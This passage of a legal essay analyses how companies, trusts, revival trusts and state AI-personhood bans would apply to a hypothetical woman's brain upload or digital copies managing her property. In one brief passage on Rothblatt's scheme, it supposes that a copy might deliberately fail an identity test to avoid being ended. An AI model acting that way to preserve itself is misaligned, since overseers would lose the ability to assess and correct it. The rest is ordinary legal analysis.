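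The main legal obstacle is that the uniform statute on LLCs, which several states have adopted, dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern gives the example of a family company whose last surviving parent dies, leaving the children thirty days to elect themselves members. Ada's company would likewise lose its last member if the scan killed her. Ninety days might be enough to get an upload running, but not for a client whose brain will spend decades in storage. And unless the upload is legally a person, it can't become a member and prevent the dissolution.

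The statute lists the rules that an operating agreement can't change. The 90-day rule isn't among them, so Bayern concludes that the founder can override it in the agreement. He acknowledges that the omission may be an oversight. If it is, a legislature could easily correct it. New York has a stricter default rule, under which a company dissolves whenever it has no members, though the statute makes exceptions. Bayern argues that one permissive state is enough, because other states apply the law of the company's home state to its internal affairs.

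Bayern's main opponent on the law is Matthew Scherer. As Bayern reports the argument, Scherer points out that New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", and infers that a company without members is no longer an LLC. Scherer also expects courts to reject a reading so far from what legislators had in mind. Bayern answers that a definition can't override a statute's operative provisions, which plainly provide for companies that have temporarily lost their members. This is convincing for a gap of a few weeks, but much less so for a company meant to run for centuries, since a 90-day limit suggests that the drafters expected a new member to join. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern still maintained that such companies work under existing law, while granting that everything in law is open to dispute.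 Ada would be risking her savings on how a judge resolves this dispute.

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts that the technique works but argues that legal entities with no human controllers greatly worsen the threat from AI. Ada's company exists to look after one woman's affairs, but it is legally the same kind of entity, so a law written to stop the dangerous ones would probably stop hers too.

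She can get most of the benefit without a company that has no members. Bayern describes two LLCs that own each other, so that each always has a member. He also suggests keeping human members but making it nearly impossible for them to interfere. In his extreme version, a company has 1,000 scattered members, requires 990 of them to agree to any change, and pays 20 in advance to vote no. Four sympathetic members and a rule of unanimity would usually be enough. A single friendly member is riskier, because by default that person could rewrite the agreement and take the money.

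For Ada, the members might be her sister, her solicitor and two friends, with a procedure for replacing them as they die. But if nobody can change the agreement, nobody can fix its mistakes. If it describes the qualifying upload badly and the edited copy fits the description, the members will be unable to stop the savings from going into the start-up. Courts can dissolve a deadlocked company, but they rarely do.

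Some states have moved towards letting software manage companies. *Wyoming's DAO Statutes* (2023) describes how Wyoming brought *decentralised autonomous organisations*, which run partly on blockchain programs, under its LLC law in 2021. By June 2025 Tennessee and Utah had related laws, according to the online post *Legal Personhood Corporate Ownership and Formation*. Voting rights in these organisations may attach to cryptocurrency tokens instead of shares. The laws make it less strange for a program to run a company, but they don't establish that a company can exist without members.

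A company controls only what Ada has transferred to it. Anything still in her own name when she dies passes under her will. The will could leave it to the company, since an LLC can inherit. Estate lawyers more often use a trust when assets must be held for decades before someone can take ownership.

| | When it starts | Does it survive Ada's death? | Who can hold the role | What a copy could do under it |
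|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Power of attorney** | On signature, or on a date or event she names | No, except for good-faith acts by people who don't know she has died | An individual or a legal entity, as agent | Advise a human agent while she lives; act as agent itself only if the law counts it as a person |
| **Will** | At her death | Yes, and it has no effect before then | An adult or a trust company, as executor; people and legal entities, as heirs | Inherit only if the law counts it as a person; otherwise benefit indirectly, through a company that inherits |
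| **Company** | When she sets it up and transfers property to it | Yes, if it keeps a member or a court agrees that it needs none | People or legal entities, as members; software can make the decisions if the operating agreement says so | Direct what the company owns, within the agreement, without being a person |

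## Using a trust for a revived or copied person

In a trust, one person, the *trustee*, owns property but has to use it for someone else, the *beneficiary*. The trustee invests the property, signs for it and can sell it, and the beneficiary can sue a trustee who steals or neglects it. The *settlor*, who sets up the trust, can also name a *trust protector*, someone other than the trustee who can change the trust or decide questions under it. Ada could put her shares into a trust next week and act as trustee herself while she is well. When she died or could no longer decide, a trust company would take over without the gap that a power of attorney would leave, and it could go on using the same AI to pay the same bills.

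Cryonics clients already use revival trusts, which are adapted from the dynasty trusts that rich families use to pass wealth down several generations. *What's the Purpose of a Revival Trust?* (2018), an article from the Michigan trust company Greenleaf Trust, also covers people who hope to return from a "mind file", meaning data about themselves that future software might turn into a conscious version of them. Ada's letters would be a kind of mind file.

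Few people have tried any of this. Illinois Lawyer Now's *Revival Trusts* (2024) cites an estimate that 1,500 Americans have arranged to have their remains frozen. Mark House, an Arizona estate lawyer who works with the cryonics organisation Alcor, told Bloomberg Government that he had worked with about 100 people planning to be preserved. Alcor's *Asset Preservation Trust* offers members a model document to take to their own lawyers and sets a minimum of $500,000. House asks for the same amount, so that trustees' fees don't drain the fund.

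For people with less money, Alcor's *Multi-Investor Future Income Trust* describes a pooled version with a minimum of $25,000 and a set-up fee of $5,000. Each client has a separate trust, which receives only cash and uses it to buy shares in one investment company. Later clients pay the current share price, so nobody gains or loses by dying early. When a client is revived, the trustee cashes in the shares. The company may spend no more than 1.5% a year on costs. If the investments earned 3% a year above inflation for 200 years, untaxed, $25,000 would grow to about $9.2 million without costs and to about $490,000 with costs at the 1.5% limit.

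### Two old rules in the way

A trust normally needs an *ascertainable beneficiary*, somebody a court can identify who can enforce the trustee's duties. In the lecture *Reasoning from the Unborn to the Undead*, Levenberg (2011) explained that a cryonically preserved person can't fill this role, because the law regards them as dead and the dead can't be beneficiaries. A trust for the preserved Ada and nobody else would therefore have no beneficiary and would not be a trust.

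When Alcor set up a trust to pay for its patients' storage, it named itself as beneficiary because the patients had no legal existence. Drafting the trust took almost eight years, including nearly four working with lawyers who mostly explained the difficulties. The trust is workable, but it has an obvious weakness because Alcor both enforces it and sends it the bills. As a partial safeguard, three of the five trustees must normally have a relative or partner in storage.

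The *rule against perpetuities* limits how far ahead an owner can tie up property. In its traditional form, a future right to property must become somebody's definite right, if it ever does, no later than 21 years after the death of some person who was alive when the trust began. If the last such person to die is Ada's great-niece, who is three and will live to 93, the deadline is 111 years away (90 plus 21). The traditional rule voids a gift from the beginning if it could conceivably miss the deadline, whatever happens later. So if Ada leaves everything to her first upload, and the upload could start in year 112, the gift is void.

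This rule has since come to vary widely among American states. JOTWELL, a site where law professors review each other's work, traces the change to a 1986 federal tax on transfers that skip a generation, after which states competed to attract trusts by weakening or repealing the rule. According to Bloomberg Government, many states still limit trusts to between 90 and 100 years, while Arizona allows 500 and Florida 1,000. Greenleaf Trust's *Cryogenics and Revival Trusts* (2024) lists Delaware and South Dakota among those that have repealed the rule. In many parts of Australia, the beneficiary must be able to claim the property within 80 years, according to Falconer's *You can now be frozen after death in Australia* (2024), which also warns of "cryonic refugees" who wake up with no money and nobody they know.

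If the more hopeful forecasts for emulation are right, 80 years could be enough for Ada's first upload. It is less likely to be enough for her office, because she wants the right to direct her property to pass from one copy to the next, and each successor's right begins later than the one before. A copy that takes over in 2190 would be too late in most places that still have the rule.

### Levenberg's ways round the first rule

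Levenberg's preferred solution is to treat preserved people as *intermediate beings*, in the same legal category as the frozen embryos in the divorce case *Davis v. Davis*. The wife wanted to donate the embryos and the husband wanted to discard them. The Tennessee Supreme Court held that they were neither persons nor property, but belonged to an interim category that deserved special respect because of its potential for human life. Trust law already allows a child who is conceived but not yet born to be the sole beneficiary of a trust. If the preserved Ada had the same standing, her trust would need no other beneficiary, and a court would appoint a guardian to defend the trust.

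A court would first have to find that a preserved person has the potential for life, although nobody has ever been revived. Levenberg argues that courts adopt legal fictions when they need them. In perpetuities cases, they long presumed that a woman of eighty could have children and refused to hear evidence against it. He also argues that a cryonics contract, unlike a burial plot, shows an intention to go on living. Still, he thinks a court is fairly unlikely to make this finding, because courts are cautious and most people think of the preserved as dead.

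*Davis* is also a weaker precedent than it seems. Clinics routinely produce babies from frozen embryos, but no one has revived a preserved person. The special respect the court gave the embryos also didn't save them, since the husband won. Alabama's Supreme Court went further in 2024 by treating frozen embryos as children under the state's wrongful death law, and cryonics planners are still working out the implications. These rulings don't help a copy built from letters, because it has no preserved body that might be revived.

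Levenberg thinks that treating the person who may one day be revived as a *contingent beneficiary* is most likely to succeed. A grandfather can already leave money in trust to grandchildren who haven't been conceived yet, and if someone challenges the trust, the court appoints a representative for them. Levenberg would have the court do the same for the person who may be revived. This would protect a future interest that may never come into existence, without requiring the court to change its view of death.

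If the revived person is treated as an unconceived child, they can't be the only beneficiary. The trust must include somebody else, who can probably draw on the money and can certainly challenge the arrangement. Opponents will also object that revival, unlike birth, is not an everyday event. Levenberg answers that the burden of proof lies on the challenger, because courts carry out a settlor's wishes unless they are impossible or against public policy. That helps, but Ada's relatives would claim that hers are impossible, and they could hire a neuroscientist to say so. The rule against perpetuities also still applies, because an unconceived child doesn't count as a person alive when the trust began.

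A trust still looks like the most promising option for Ada. The argument for it depends on a person who may exist later. It matters little whether that person is revived from a frozen body, copied from a brain scan or reconstructed from a box of letters, provided the law eventually counts the result as a person.

She could also set up an ordinary dynasty trust for her relatives, with a clause that ends the trust if she is revived. Lawyers call such a clause a *condition subsequent*. Levenberg argues that nobody can challenge the clause until someone is revived, because until then there is no dispute for a court to settle. By then, he expects judges to admire the settlor's foresight. But the relatives may already have spent the money, and no court will appoint anyone to stop them on the preserved person's behalf. In a state that applies the traditional perpetuities rule, a court can also consider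 at the outset whether the clause might take effect too late.

The remaining routes use trusts for a purpose instead of a person. Charitable trusts can last forever in every state, and the attorney general enforces them. Levenberg suggests attaching the revival clause to one of these, so that the money helps the poor for a century and then returns to its revived donor. Courts don't usually let people attach a private purpose to a charity, and he admits that this isn't his best argument. A trust for the upkeep of a grave may also last forever, and he considers treating the freezing tank as the grave. The Cryonics Institute in Michigan is already classed as a cemetery. But a court would allow only a reasonable sum, perhaps $100,000, and would probably dismiss the idea that a server is a grave.

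Thomas Simmons offers a more developed version in *A Trust for Ted's Head* (2019), about the baseball player Ted Williams. According to the review in JOTWELL, his "cryo-trust" would own the body, sue the storage company if it broke its contract, decide when to attempt revival, and support the revived person afterwards. An *enforcer* with legal duties, rather than a beneficiary, would supervise the trustee. Simmons had already proposed an enforcer in *A Will for Willa Cather* (2018), for an imaginary trust to keep the novelist's letters private.

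The enforcer solves the problem only where the law permits one. Many places also set a separate time limit on purpose trusts. Michigan's limit is 21 years, and a judge there can remove money from some purpose trusts if the settlor put in more than the purpose needs. Simmons therefore recommends South Dakota or the Cayman Islands. Ada could combine an enforcer with named beneficiaries, so that the trust survives if a court rejects either arrangement.

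### Whether the revived person is the settlor

The lawyers who draft these trusts disagree about whether the revived person will be the same person as the client. House treats the two as legally different. One reason he gives is that people can't be beneficiaries of their own trusts. That is too broad, since millions of Americans benefit from living trusts they set up themselves, but such trusts give much weaker protection against the settlor's creditors. He also wants to avoid having to reverse a death certificate. In the trusts he drafts, the revived person is the only beneficiary.

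Peggy Hoyt, a planner in Florida, regards the revived person as the same person. She thinks a trust needs active beneficiaries, so she often has it pay the client's family or the cryonics facility until the client is revived. A facility or charity is useful because it may still exist after the family has died out. Hoyt requires her clients to define revival, and their definitions vary widely. Some accept an upload, some would accept a human clone, which would share their genes but none of their memories, and others accept only the person they are now, with every memory.

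House's view suits Ada better because it doesn't require her upload to be Ada. The trust can describe a future beneficiary, much as her instruction to the AI describes the holder of an office. This also works if the upload starts while she is still alive, when most judges would find it absurd to call it the same person. House's choice of a sole beneficiary who doesn't exist yet is riskier, but she can combine his view of identity with Hoyt's practice of paying somebody now.

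Tax could still make the identity question expensive. According to Knutson, in *To Freeze Yourself at Death, There's an Estate Planning Trust for That*, the American tax authority hasn't said whether it would treat a revived person as the old taxpayer or a new one, and the same money might be taxed at preservation and again at revival. It is also unclear whether an upload would be a taxpayer at all.

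### What the protector does

House gives the protector the certifier's job of deciding whether revival has happened. In a trust, that decision releases money, and a beneficiary can challenge it in court.

John Dedon, a Virginia lawyer who has drafted several such trusts, explained in *Legal Times* in 2006 why the trustee shouldn't have this job. He wrote that only a large institution is likely to last long enough to manage the money, but a bank is neither able nor willing to inspect a cryonics facility, follow changes in the law and hire experts. He would give that work to a law firm as protector, which could also move the trust to a state with friendlier laws, replace the trustee, and amend the terms in specified circumstances. House expects protectors to need replacing over several centuries, and has worked with Alcor on committees that take over when the first protector dies and appoint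 new members after a set number of years.

Dedon also wanted the revived person to regain control gradually. *Functions of a Trust Protector During Biostasis* (Dedon, 2006) defines "revived" as functional and able to live independently, a state that might take weeks or months to reach. The protector decides how much autonomy the person has at each stage and helps to decide when they gain full control. The trust may then end, or the trustee may keep managing the money until the person feels ready. Alcor's patient care trust has a similar standard, with Alcor acting for patients until they are conscious, functional and able to act for themselves.

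All of this assumes a patient who recovers slowly in a hospital bed. Ada's upload might pass every test of competence within a minute of starting, and so might five others. Releasing control in stages would still be useful, mainly to give rivals time to appear and experts time to look for edits. The trustee might pay only the upload's running costs for the first month and let it direct investments after a year. Dedon's test also doesn't establish who the patient is, since a stranger can be functional and independent. In a cryonics facility, the label on the tank normally identifies the patient.

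In *Options for Safe, Secure and Legal Asset Preservation for Post-Resuscitation Access*, the cryonicist Idun asked colleagues in about 2008 to list everything that could go wrong. One entry suggests guidelines for deciding whether a revived person is "really you", such as having certain memories, or being recognised by acquaintances or an expert panel. The question of which law would govern somebody whose consciousness had moved to a non-biological body is listed without an answer, and the section headed "Identity" is empty.

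The same list warns that trustees and storage companies may delay revival to keep collecting fees, and recommends paying them a bonus when revival succeeds. The Society for Venturism's *The Venturist Cryonics Trust Agreement*, drafted in 2012, provides a fund for such bonuses. This is sensible for frozen bodies, because each can be revived only once. But if Ada is revived as software, a bonus for every working copy would reward a company for making more copies, so Ada should offer the bonus only once or not at all.

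### Challenges from relatives

Many of the disputes so far have been about bodies. After Ted Williams died in 2002, his children fought over whether he had wanted cremation or freezing, and the evidence for freezing was a small signed note. His body went to Alcor, and his elder daughter settled for money. *Court Upholds Head-Freezing Contract*, from Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation, describes an Iowa case in which a man had arranged for Alcor to preserve his head, but his brother and sister buried him. The trial judge thought he had no power to make the siblings apply to have the body dug up, but Alcor won on appeal.

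Mohammed (2024), in *Rest in Freeze*, searched a legal database for American federal and state statutes on cryonics and found none. Romanis and Mullock (2023), in *Cryopreservation and current legal problems*, conclude that the law of England and Wales is poorly equipped to protect the dead or their families. Because nobody has been revived, no revived person has sued a trustee for the money, and the central promise of a revival trust, that the trustee will pay on revival, remains untested.

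Relatives can challenge a trust sooner than that. Dedon suggests giving them benefits they would lose if the challenge succeeded, such as limited use of a beach house or capped payments for health and education. This also supplies the living beneficiaries the trust needs. He would add a *no-contest clause*, which disinherits any beneficiary who challenges the trust and loses. Florida courts won't enforce such a clause, so a client who chooses Florida for its 1,000-year limit gives up that protection.

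The trust must also say what happens if revival proves impossible. Greenleaf Trust points out that if the money goes to the settlor's heirs after a thousand years, there could be thousands of them, each entitled to a trivial sum. Kim Kamin, a Chicago wealth adviser whom Knutson interviewed, recommends a termination date. Victoria Haneman, a law professor at Creighton University who studies the taxation of revival, advises naming a charity to receive what is left. Someone still has to decide that revival is impossible, and a facility that would lose its fees as a result has a conflict of interest.

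*Climate Conscious Advocacy and Perpetual Burdens* (Haneman, 2024) reviews an article on climate change and estate planning. In it, Haneman objects more generally to trusts that last for ever, arguing that they fix one person's preferences under present conditions and burden both the beneficiaries and the community. Ada's copies could make the same complaint. Giving a protector power to amend the trust would partly answer it, but would replace Ada's fixed preferences with those of a law firm she has never met.

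### When two copies claim

Suppose the biological Ada has died and her trust, written on the cryonics model, directs the trustee to pay "the settlor when she is revived". Her upload and its fork both claim the money. A trustee who pays the wrong person may have to replace the money, so the trustee will probably freeze the fund and ask the protector to decide. If the trust doesn't give the protector that power, the trustee will ask a court, which might choose the copy that started first, divide the money, or hold that the words don't describe anyone. The Venturist agreement, for example, provides for payment to members "when they are reanimated" and has no clause for two who claim to be the same member.

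Dedon's advice to married couples is the nearest existing guide. A husband and wife can share one trust that ends when the first of them is revived, or each have a separate trust that lasts until that spouse is revived. If Ada follows the shared model, the first copy takes everything, even if it is first by only half a second. She can't follow the separate model, because she doesn't know how many copies there will be.

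Equal shares are worse, though they look fairer, because the company that runs the copies can shrink each share by starting more copies. If the trust holds $600,000, two copies get $300,000 each. If the company starts another 58 before the trustee pays, each of the 60 gets $10,000, and the company could charge all of them for hosting. Ada would need to set a date after which no new copy can share, or limit the number of copies that can.

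A safer trust never pays its capital to a copy. The trustee keeps the shares for as long as the law allows and takes investment instructions from one copy at a time, the holder of Ada's office. It pays each qualifying copy a fixed amount for running costs, up to a combined yearly limit, and pays Ada's sister an income. If a second copy appears, the trustee has handed over nothing it can't recover except a few months' running costs. The protector decides who holds the office, and until then the AI follows the rule for vacancies in Ada's office instruction.

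Under these terms, the fork can claim its running costs without proving that the upload isn't Ada. The fork may still want the office, and it can bring its own expert to the protector. The sister can enforce the trust in the meantime. But if she is to receive the capital when no copy ever qualifies, she has a reason to tell the protector that neither copy sounds like Ada.

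## Checking whether the law will recognise the copy

Under the trust just described, the upload can direct Ada's investments without owning them. But if the trustee stops following its directions, somebody has to sue the trustee, and only a *legal person* (anyone or anything that can hold legal rights and duties) can do that. Humans and companies are legal persons, but software isn't one anywhere in the United States, and four states have passed laws to keep it that way. An upload is software, so Ada needs to know whether those laws cover it.

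### What the four laws provide

Idaho passed the first of them in 2022. North Dakota followed in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026.

Idaho and Utah ban legal personhood for AI outright. The Idaho section, in Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023), provides that artificial intelligence, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI. The definitions in Counsel Stack's *Utah Code Ann. § 63G-32-101* (2026) count the courts, the legislature and any agency that makes rules or judges cases as governmental entities. A later legislature can generally repeal the ban, so in practice it binds judges and officials.

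The other two states only define the word "person". Liebman (2026) explains in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that North Dakota's legislators started with a ban and amended it into a general definition. The final text, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, excludes AI from the meaning of "person" in the state's statutes. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts all four laws as bans, which overstates what North Dakota's law does. A North Dakota judge must read the statutes as excluding AI but, unlike a Utah judge, could still recognise a right that comes from judge-made law.

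Tennessee's bill became law in April 2026. According to the action log in FastDemocracy's *HB 849*, the House substituted the Senate's version on 8 April, and that version had become Public Chapter 781 by 28 April. AI Frontiers also counted it as law in September. Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, published in The Regulatory Review in June, was therefore out of date in listing it among the pending bills.

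The Tennessee law as enacted excludes AI, algorithms, hardware, "a software program" and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person". According to LegiList's *SB 837*, the original bill did the same for "life" and "natural person". The law firm Orrick's summary still gives a broad version, so a lawyer who checks only the summary will get the scope wrong.

### Whether an upload is artificial intelligence

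Neither Idaho nor Utah defines artificial intelligence. Ada's lawyer could therefore argue that the upload's intelligence isn't artificial, because it was copied from a person rather than designed. He could also argue that the legislators weren't thinking of uploads. Liebman reports that the Idaho sponsor warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

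This argument would probably fail. Most people would call a thinking computer program AI, whatever its origins, and a court that was unsure could rely instead on the term "inanimate object", which appears in the Idaho, North Dakota and Utah laws. The upload would do better to claim that it is human. But Utah defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*, and an upload has no cells, no DNA and no parents in the usual sense.

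Muzyka (2013), in *The Right to be Uploaded*, suggests in reply that the law could treat an upload as someone whose whole brain is a prosthesis. A person with a prosthetic arm is still a person, and so is one whose surgeons have replaced damaged parts of the brain. This is persuasive for a patient who has many small operations over ten years, since no single operation seems to end her membership of the species. It is much less persuasive for software that started on a server while Ada was across town.

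The word "granted" in the Idaho law allows another argument. The upload could say that it doesn't need Idaho to grant it personhood, because it is Ada, who has been a person since birth. That works only if the upload is Ada, which a declaration of authority deliberately leaves open. The argument wouldn't work in Utah, where officials are forbidden to recognise personhood in AI as well as to grant it.

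In Tennessee, the upload can't win by arguing about the meaning of "artificial", because it is a software program. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, a bill from the 2025–2026 session that AI Frontiers did not count among the enacted laws, is nearly as broad. It covers any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" by computational methods. An emulation might reply that it has those functions rather than simulating them. But the bill would also declare AI systems nonsentient for all purposes, so a judge would be unlikely to accept that argument.

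The Ohio bill would also interfere with Ada's ways of managing without personhood. It would void any appointment of an AI system as a company's manager or to a "similar role", which threatens the company whose operating agreement puts software in charge. It would attribute assets "associated with an AI system" to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. Read literally, that could give the hosting company a claim to shares on which the upload only advised, although the trustee would answer that the shares already have an owner. Because an "owner" includes anyone who controls or operates an AI system, a trustee who runs the upload might have to pay for any harm it does, and a cautious trust company might decline the job.

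None of this affects a cryonics client who wakes up in her own body. She might even benefit from the politics behind these laws. *California Law Review*'s *Legal Personhood of Potential People* compares the denial of personhood to AI with its extension to embryos, and notes that Utah has made it state policy that unborn persons have the same right to life as born ones. Levenberg's comparison between preserved people and frozen embryos could appeal to a legislature with that view, but it wouldn't help a copy running on a server.

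Ada's trust can still work under the four enacted laws, because a trustee can take the upload's advice without treating it as a person. AI Frontiers points out that the laws also don't address whether non-persons can run a corporation. The upload has no way to complain, so Ada should give a human, such as her sister or an enforcer, the duty to sue on its behalf. In a state that allows neither arrangement, the upload has to rely on the trustee's goodwill.

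### Whether such laws are a good idea

Sponsors of bills that deny AI personhood mostly worry about blame. In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, Cody Maynard, who sponsored a bill in Oklahoma, argues that companies must not be able to shift blame for accidents onto their AI. Sital Kalantry, a law professor, gives the example of a self-driving car. If the car were a legal person, its victims might have trouble holding the manufacturer liable. A company could likewise start an upload with no money, let it sign bad contracts, and leave the creditors to sue the upload. But lawmakers have long dealt with companies without assets, partly by requiring insurance or a minimum of capital, and they could require the same for uploads.

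Copying is harder to deal with. AI Frontiers opposes the bans but concedes that a single company could create huge numbers of digital persons and, if they could vote, gain enormous political power. Ada's trust can limit payments to guard against extra copies, but a democracy can't withhold votes from people who are already entitled to them.

AI Frontiers would therefore ban only AI voting and leave other kinds of legal status open. A narrow status that let an AI agent own assets, and let creditors sue to take them, might make the agent behave better because it would have something to lose, though AI Frontiers acknowledges that nobody knows whether it would. An upload is a more promising candidate for this status than most software, because Ada already pays her debts and fears being sued, and her upload would presumably inherit those habits, though the clinic's edited copy might not.

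Liebman objects that the bans don't fit the leading theories of legal personhood. On what he calls the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything the law gives rights or duties, which already includes companies and ships. So Utah's sponsor was wrong to describe his bill as limiting personhood to human beings. This is a good criticism of the sponsor, but it doesn't help the upload much, because a theory that allows nearly anything to be a legal person gives no reason to make an upload one.

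The most useful criticism for Ada is Rost's complaint that none of these laws expires or provides for scientific review. He suggests a *sunset clause*, under which a law lapses after ten years unless legislators renew it, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. If Ada's upload starts in 2070, a law passed in 2026 with a sunset clause would have needed renewing four times by then. Without the clause, a court in 2070 may have to apply words that legislators chose with chatbots in mind.

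The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings cases on behalf of animals, has asked a court to strike down Utah's law. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law vague and unconstitutional, and Rost reported in mid-2026 that the case was still pending. A win would let Utah's judges decide the matter themselves, and they might still decide against an upload. Meanwhile, legislators keep proposing more bills. Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Democrat in Kentucky proposed another in September. Ada would be wise to write a declaration that works in a state with a ban, even if her own state doesn't have one yet.

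### Rothblatt's scheme for recognition

Rothblatt wants a government records office to certify some copies as sharing a legal identity with their originals. She described how in a blog post, *What If the Mindware Is Buggy* (2010). A copy would have to meet three requirements:

1. The original swears that, for at least a year, the copy has shown the same mannerisms, personality, recollections, feelings, beliefs, attitudes and values as she has. She also accepts that any reward or penalty that falls on the copy will fall on her too.
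2. The original's mind file and the software that turns it into a mind (the *mindware*) meet official standards. The mind file has to be large enough to reflect the whole person, and the government would test mindware for safety and effectiveness, as it does medicines.
3. One or more psychologists attest that the two have a single identity, probably after spending an hour a week with them for at least a year.

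She bases the year on other official procedures. Immigrants wait years before they can become citizens, and some agencies have required a psychologist's letter, based on a year of therapy, before changing the sex on somebody's documents. If a copy fails or hasn't finished the year, whoever made it is responsible for it, as parents are for a child, and it can later qualify as an independent adult. A panel of experts would decide hard cases. The scheme has troublesome legal consequences, apart from the question of how much evidence a year of likeness provides.

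Accepting the copy's penalties gives the original a strong reason not to swear falsely, but also a strong reason not to swear at all. If the upload commits fraud, the biological Ada apparently goes to prison with it, or instead of it. A grant of authority exposes her to much less risk, so few solicitors would advise a client to swear the oath instead.

The oath also requires a living original. If the scanner kills Ada, nobody can swear that the upload has resembled her for a year, and every cryonics client has the same problem. In *The Legal Status of Multiple Revived Versions of a Person*, Rothblatt (2012) proposes two alternatives for the dead. Officials could cancel the original's death certificate, on the ground that her higher brain functions never irreversibly stopped, or issue the revived version a new birth certificate.

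Rothblatt thinks the choice between cancelling a death certificate and issuing a birth certificate should not affect how the law treats several revived versions, but it would greatly affect their property. If officials cancel Ada's death certificate, she legally never died, so her executor had no right to sell her house and the upload can ask for it back. If they issue a birth certificate, the upload is a new person who owns only what the trust provides. Courts are reluctant to reverse death rulings even for people with bodies. In 2013 an Ohio judge told Donald Miller Jr., who was in the courtroom, that he would have to stay legally dead because the state allowed only three years to overturn the ruling.

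More than one version could share the restored identity. Rothblatt answers the objection that they would soon grow apart by saying that an ordinary person is often "of two minds" and is still one person. This comparison leaves out how people make decisions. The biological Ada may be torn about her shares, but she sends her AI one letter, while her upload and its fork can send two that contradict each other. The scheme has no rule for choosing between them, so Ada would still need an office and a holder.

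### Ending a copy, or letting it leave

If a certified copy goes wrong later, Rothblatt would let the original send it for repair or, in the worst cases, end it painlessly. She argues that this wouldn't be murder, because the copy is part of the original's identity, which lives on. In her view, ending a copy that never obtained the certificate would be murder, because that copy is somebody else. She admits that this seems ironic, and compares it to the way the law treats suicide much more leniently than infanticide.

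The comparison fails because a person who attempts suicide chooses her own death, whereas the upload hasn't chosen to die and may be asking the biological Ada not to end its life. The rule also gives a copy that wants to stay alive a reason to fail the test deliberately, for instance by telling the psychologists that it no longer likes Ada's sister. Rothblatt adds that the copy may do with the original whatever the original may do with the copy. She presumably doesn't mean that an upload could have the biological Ada killed, but the rule as stated allows it.

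In her later article, Rothblatt proposes "no fault" differentiation, named after no-fault divorce, as a way for a copy to separate legally. A version that wants its own legal identity would apply to a court, with psychologists certifying that it has become different enough to be a new person. It would then receive a birth certificate, or perhaps a new document called a "beingness certificate". One version could also start proceedings against another that had become self-destructive. Rothblatt expects most versions to stay together.

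The procedure offers less than its name suggests. A couple seeking a no-fault divorce needn't prove that either of them has changed, but a fork would have to prove this, and one started last week might be unable to. If the original may end the copy as part of herself, a copy in danger would also need the court to act before the original did. Divorce courts spend much of their time dividing property, but the article has no rule for doing so. Ada could add one to her declaration. For example, a copy that separates might keep enough money to cover its running costs for a year and give up any claim to the office. The biological Ada might also promise in advance never to end a copy that has asked to leave.

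No Utah agency with rule-making power could operate Rothblatt's scheme at present, because doing so would require it to recognise personhood in software. An insurer or a group of trust companies could issue a similar certificate privately, but it wouldn't bind a court.

### Muzyka's options for a living original

Muzyka starts with the legal statuses an upload might have. It could be property, which its owner may freeze or erase. It could be protected as human remains are, so that a family could keep it at home like an urn but not deface it. It could have some rights without being a person, roughly as livestock do. Or it could be a human person. Ada doesn't have to choose between these, but each affects her declaration differently. If the upload is property, for example, she could leave it to somebody in her will, and that person would then own the holder of her office.

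For cases where the original and the copy are both alive, he considers keeping the copy subordinate until the original dies, then giving it everything the original had. He rejects this because it would give copies a motive to murder their originals. Ada's office instruction is similar because the office passes to her upload when she dies. Her trust weakens the motive by paying the holder only running costs, and she could also bar any copy that had a part in her death.

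He then describes three models he considers more workable. In the first, the original keeps the copy switched off until she dies, so the two never give conflicting orders. But an upload made when Ada is 60 and started when she dies at 90 will take over with no memory of the thirty years between, so it won't know if she changed her mind about the mortgage at 75. Whoever controls the switch can also decide when, or whether, to start the copy.

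The second model treats the copy as an adolescent. For three to five years the original must approve most of its actions, and if she dies in that time an appointed representative takes over. When the period ends, the copy becomes a separate adult. Muzyka acknowledges that if someone uploads a five-year-old, the copy could come of age while the original is still ten. Ada's case raises a different problem, because a woman of 85 might have to approve the decisions of a copy that thinks faster than she does. A cautious trustee would still prefer this model to Rothblatt's, because the copy gains freedom while somebody can still correct it.

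In the third model, the law immediately treats the copy as an independent adult descendant of the original, with her surname but a different first name. The copy is responsible for its own actions and doesn't share the original's copyrights or her seat on a company's board. This separate legal status would make it easier for the copy to serve as an agent under a power of attorney.

It would also make the upload an heir. In most American states, if an unmarried woman dies without a will, her descendants inherit ahead of her sister. If Ada died without one, the upload would take everything, or share it equally with any other copies the hosting company had started. A statute based on this model would need to limit inheritance by copies. Until it did, Ada's will should name the copies that should inherit and exclude the rest.

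### Control over an imitation

Legislatures have already written rules about artificial versions of real people in only one area, the law of *digital replicas*, which covers realistic computer-made imitations of someone's voice or appearance. It grew out of the *right of publicity*, a person's right to control the commercial use of their name and image.

Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) traces Tennessee's law in this area to a 1984 statute that legislators passed largely to protect the earnings of Elvis Presley's estate. The state updated it in 2024 with the ELVIS Act, in response to software that could clone a voice. According to Orrick's summary, people can now sue anyone who makes their voice or likeness available to the public knowing that they haven't authorised it. They can also sue anyone who supplies a tool whose primary purpose is to produce such imitations without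 permission.

The biological Ada could use a law like this to stop a company from selling a chatbot that talks in her voice, or she could license one for a fee. Her upload couldn't sue over the same chatbot, even if Ada had authorised the upload to use her voice, because Tennessee's definition of "person" excludes software.

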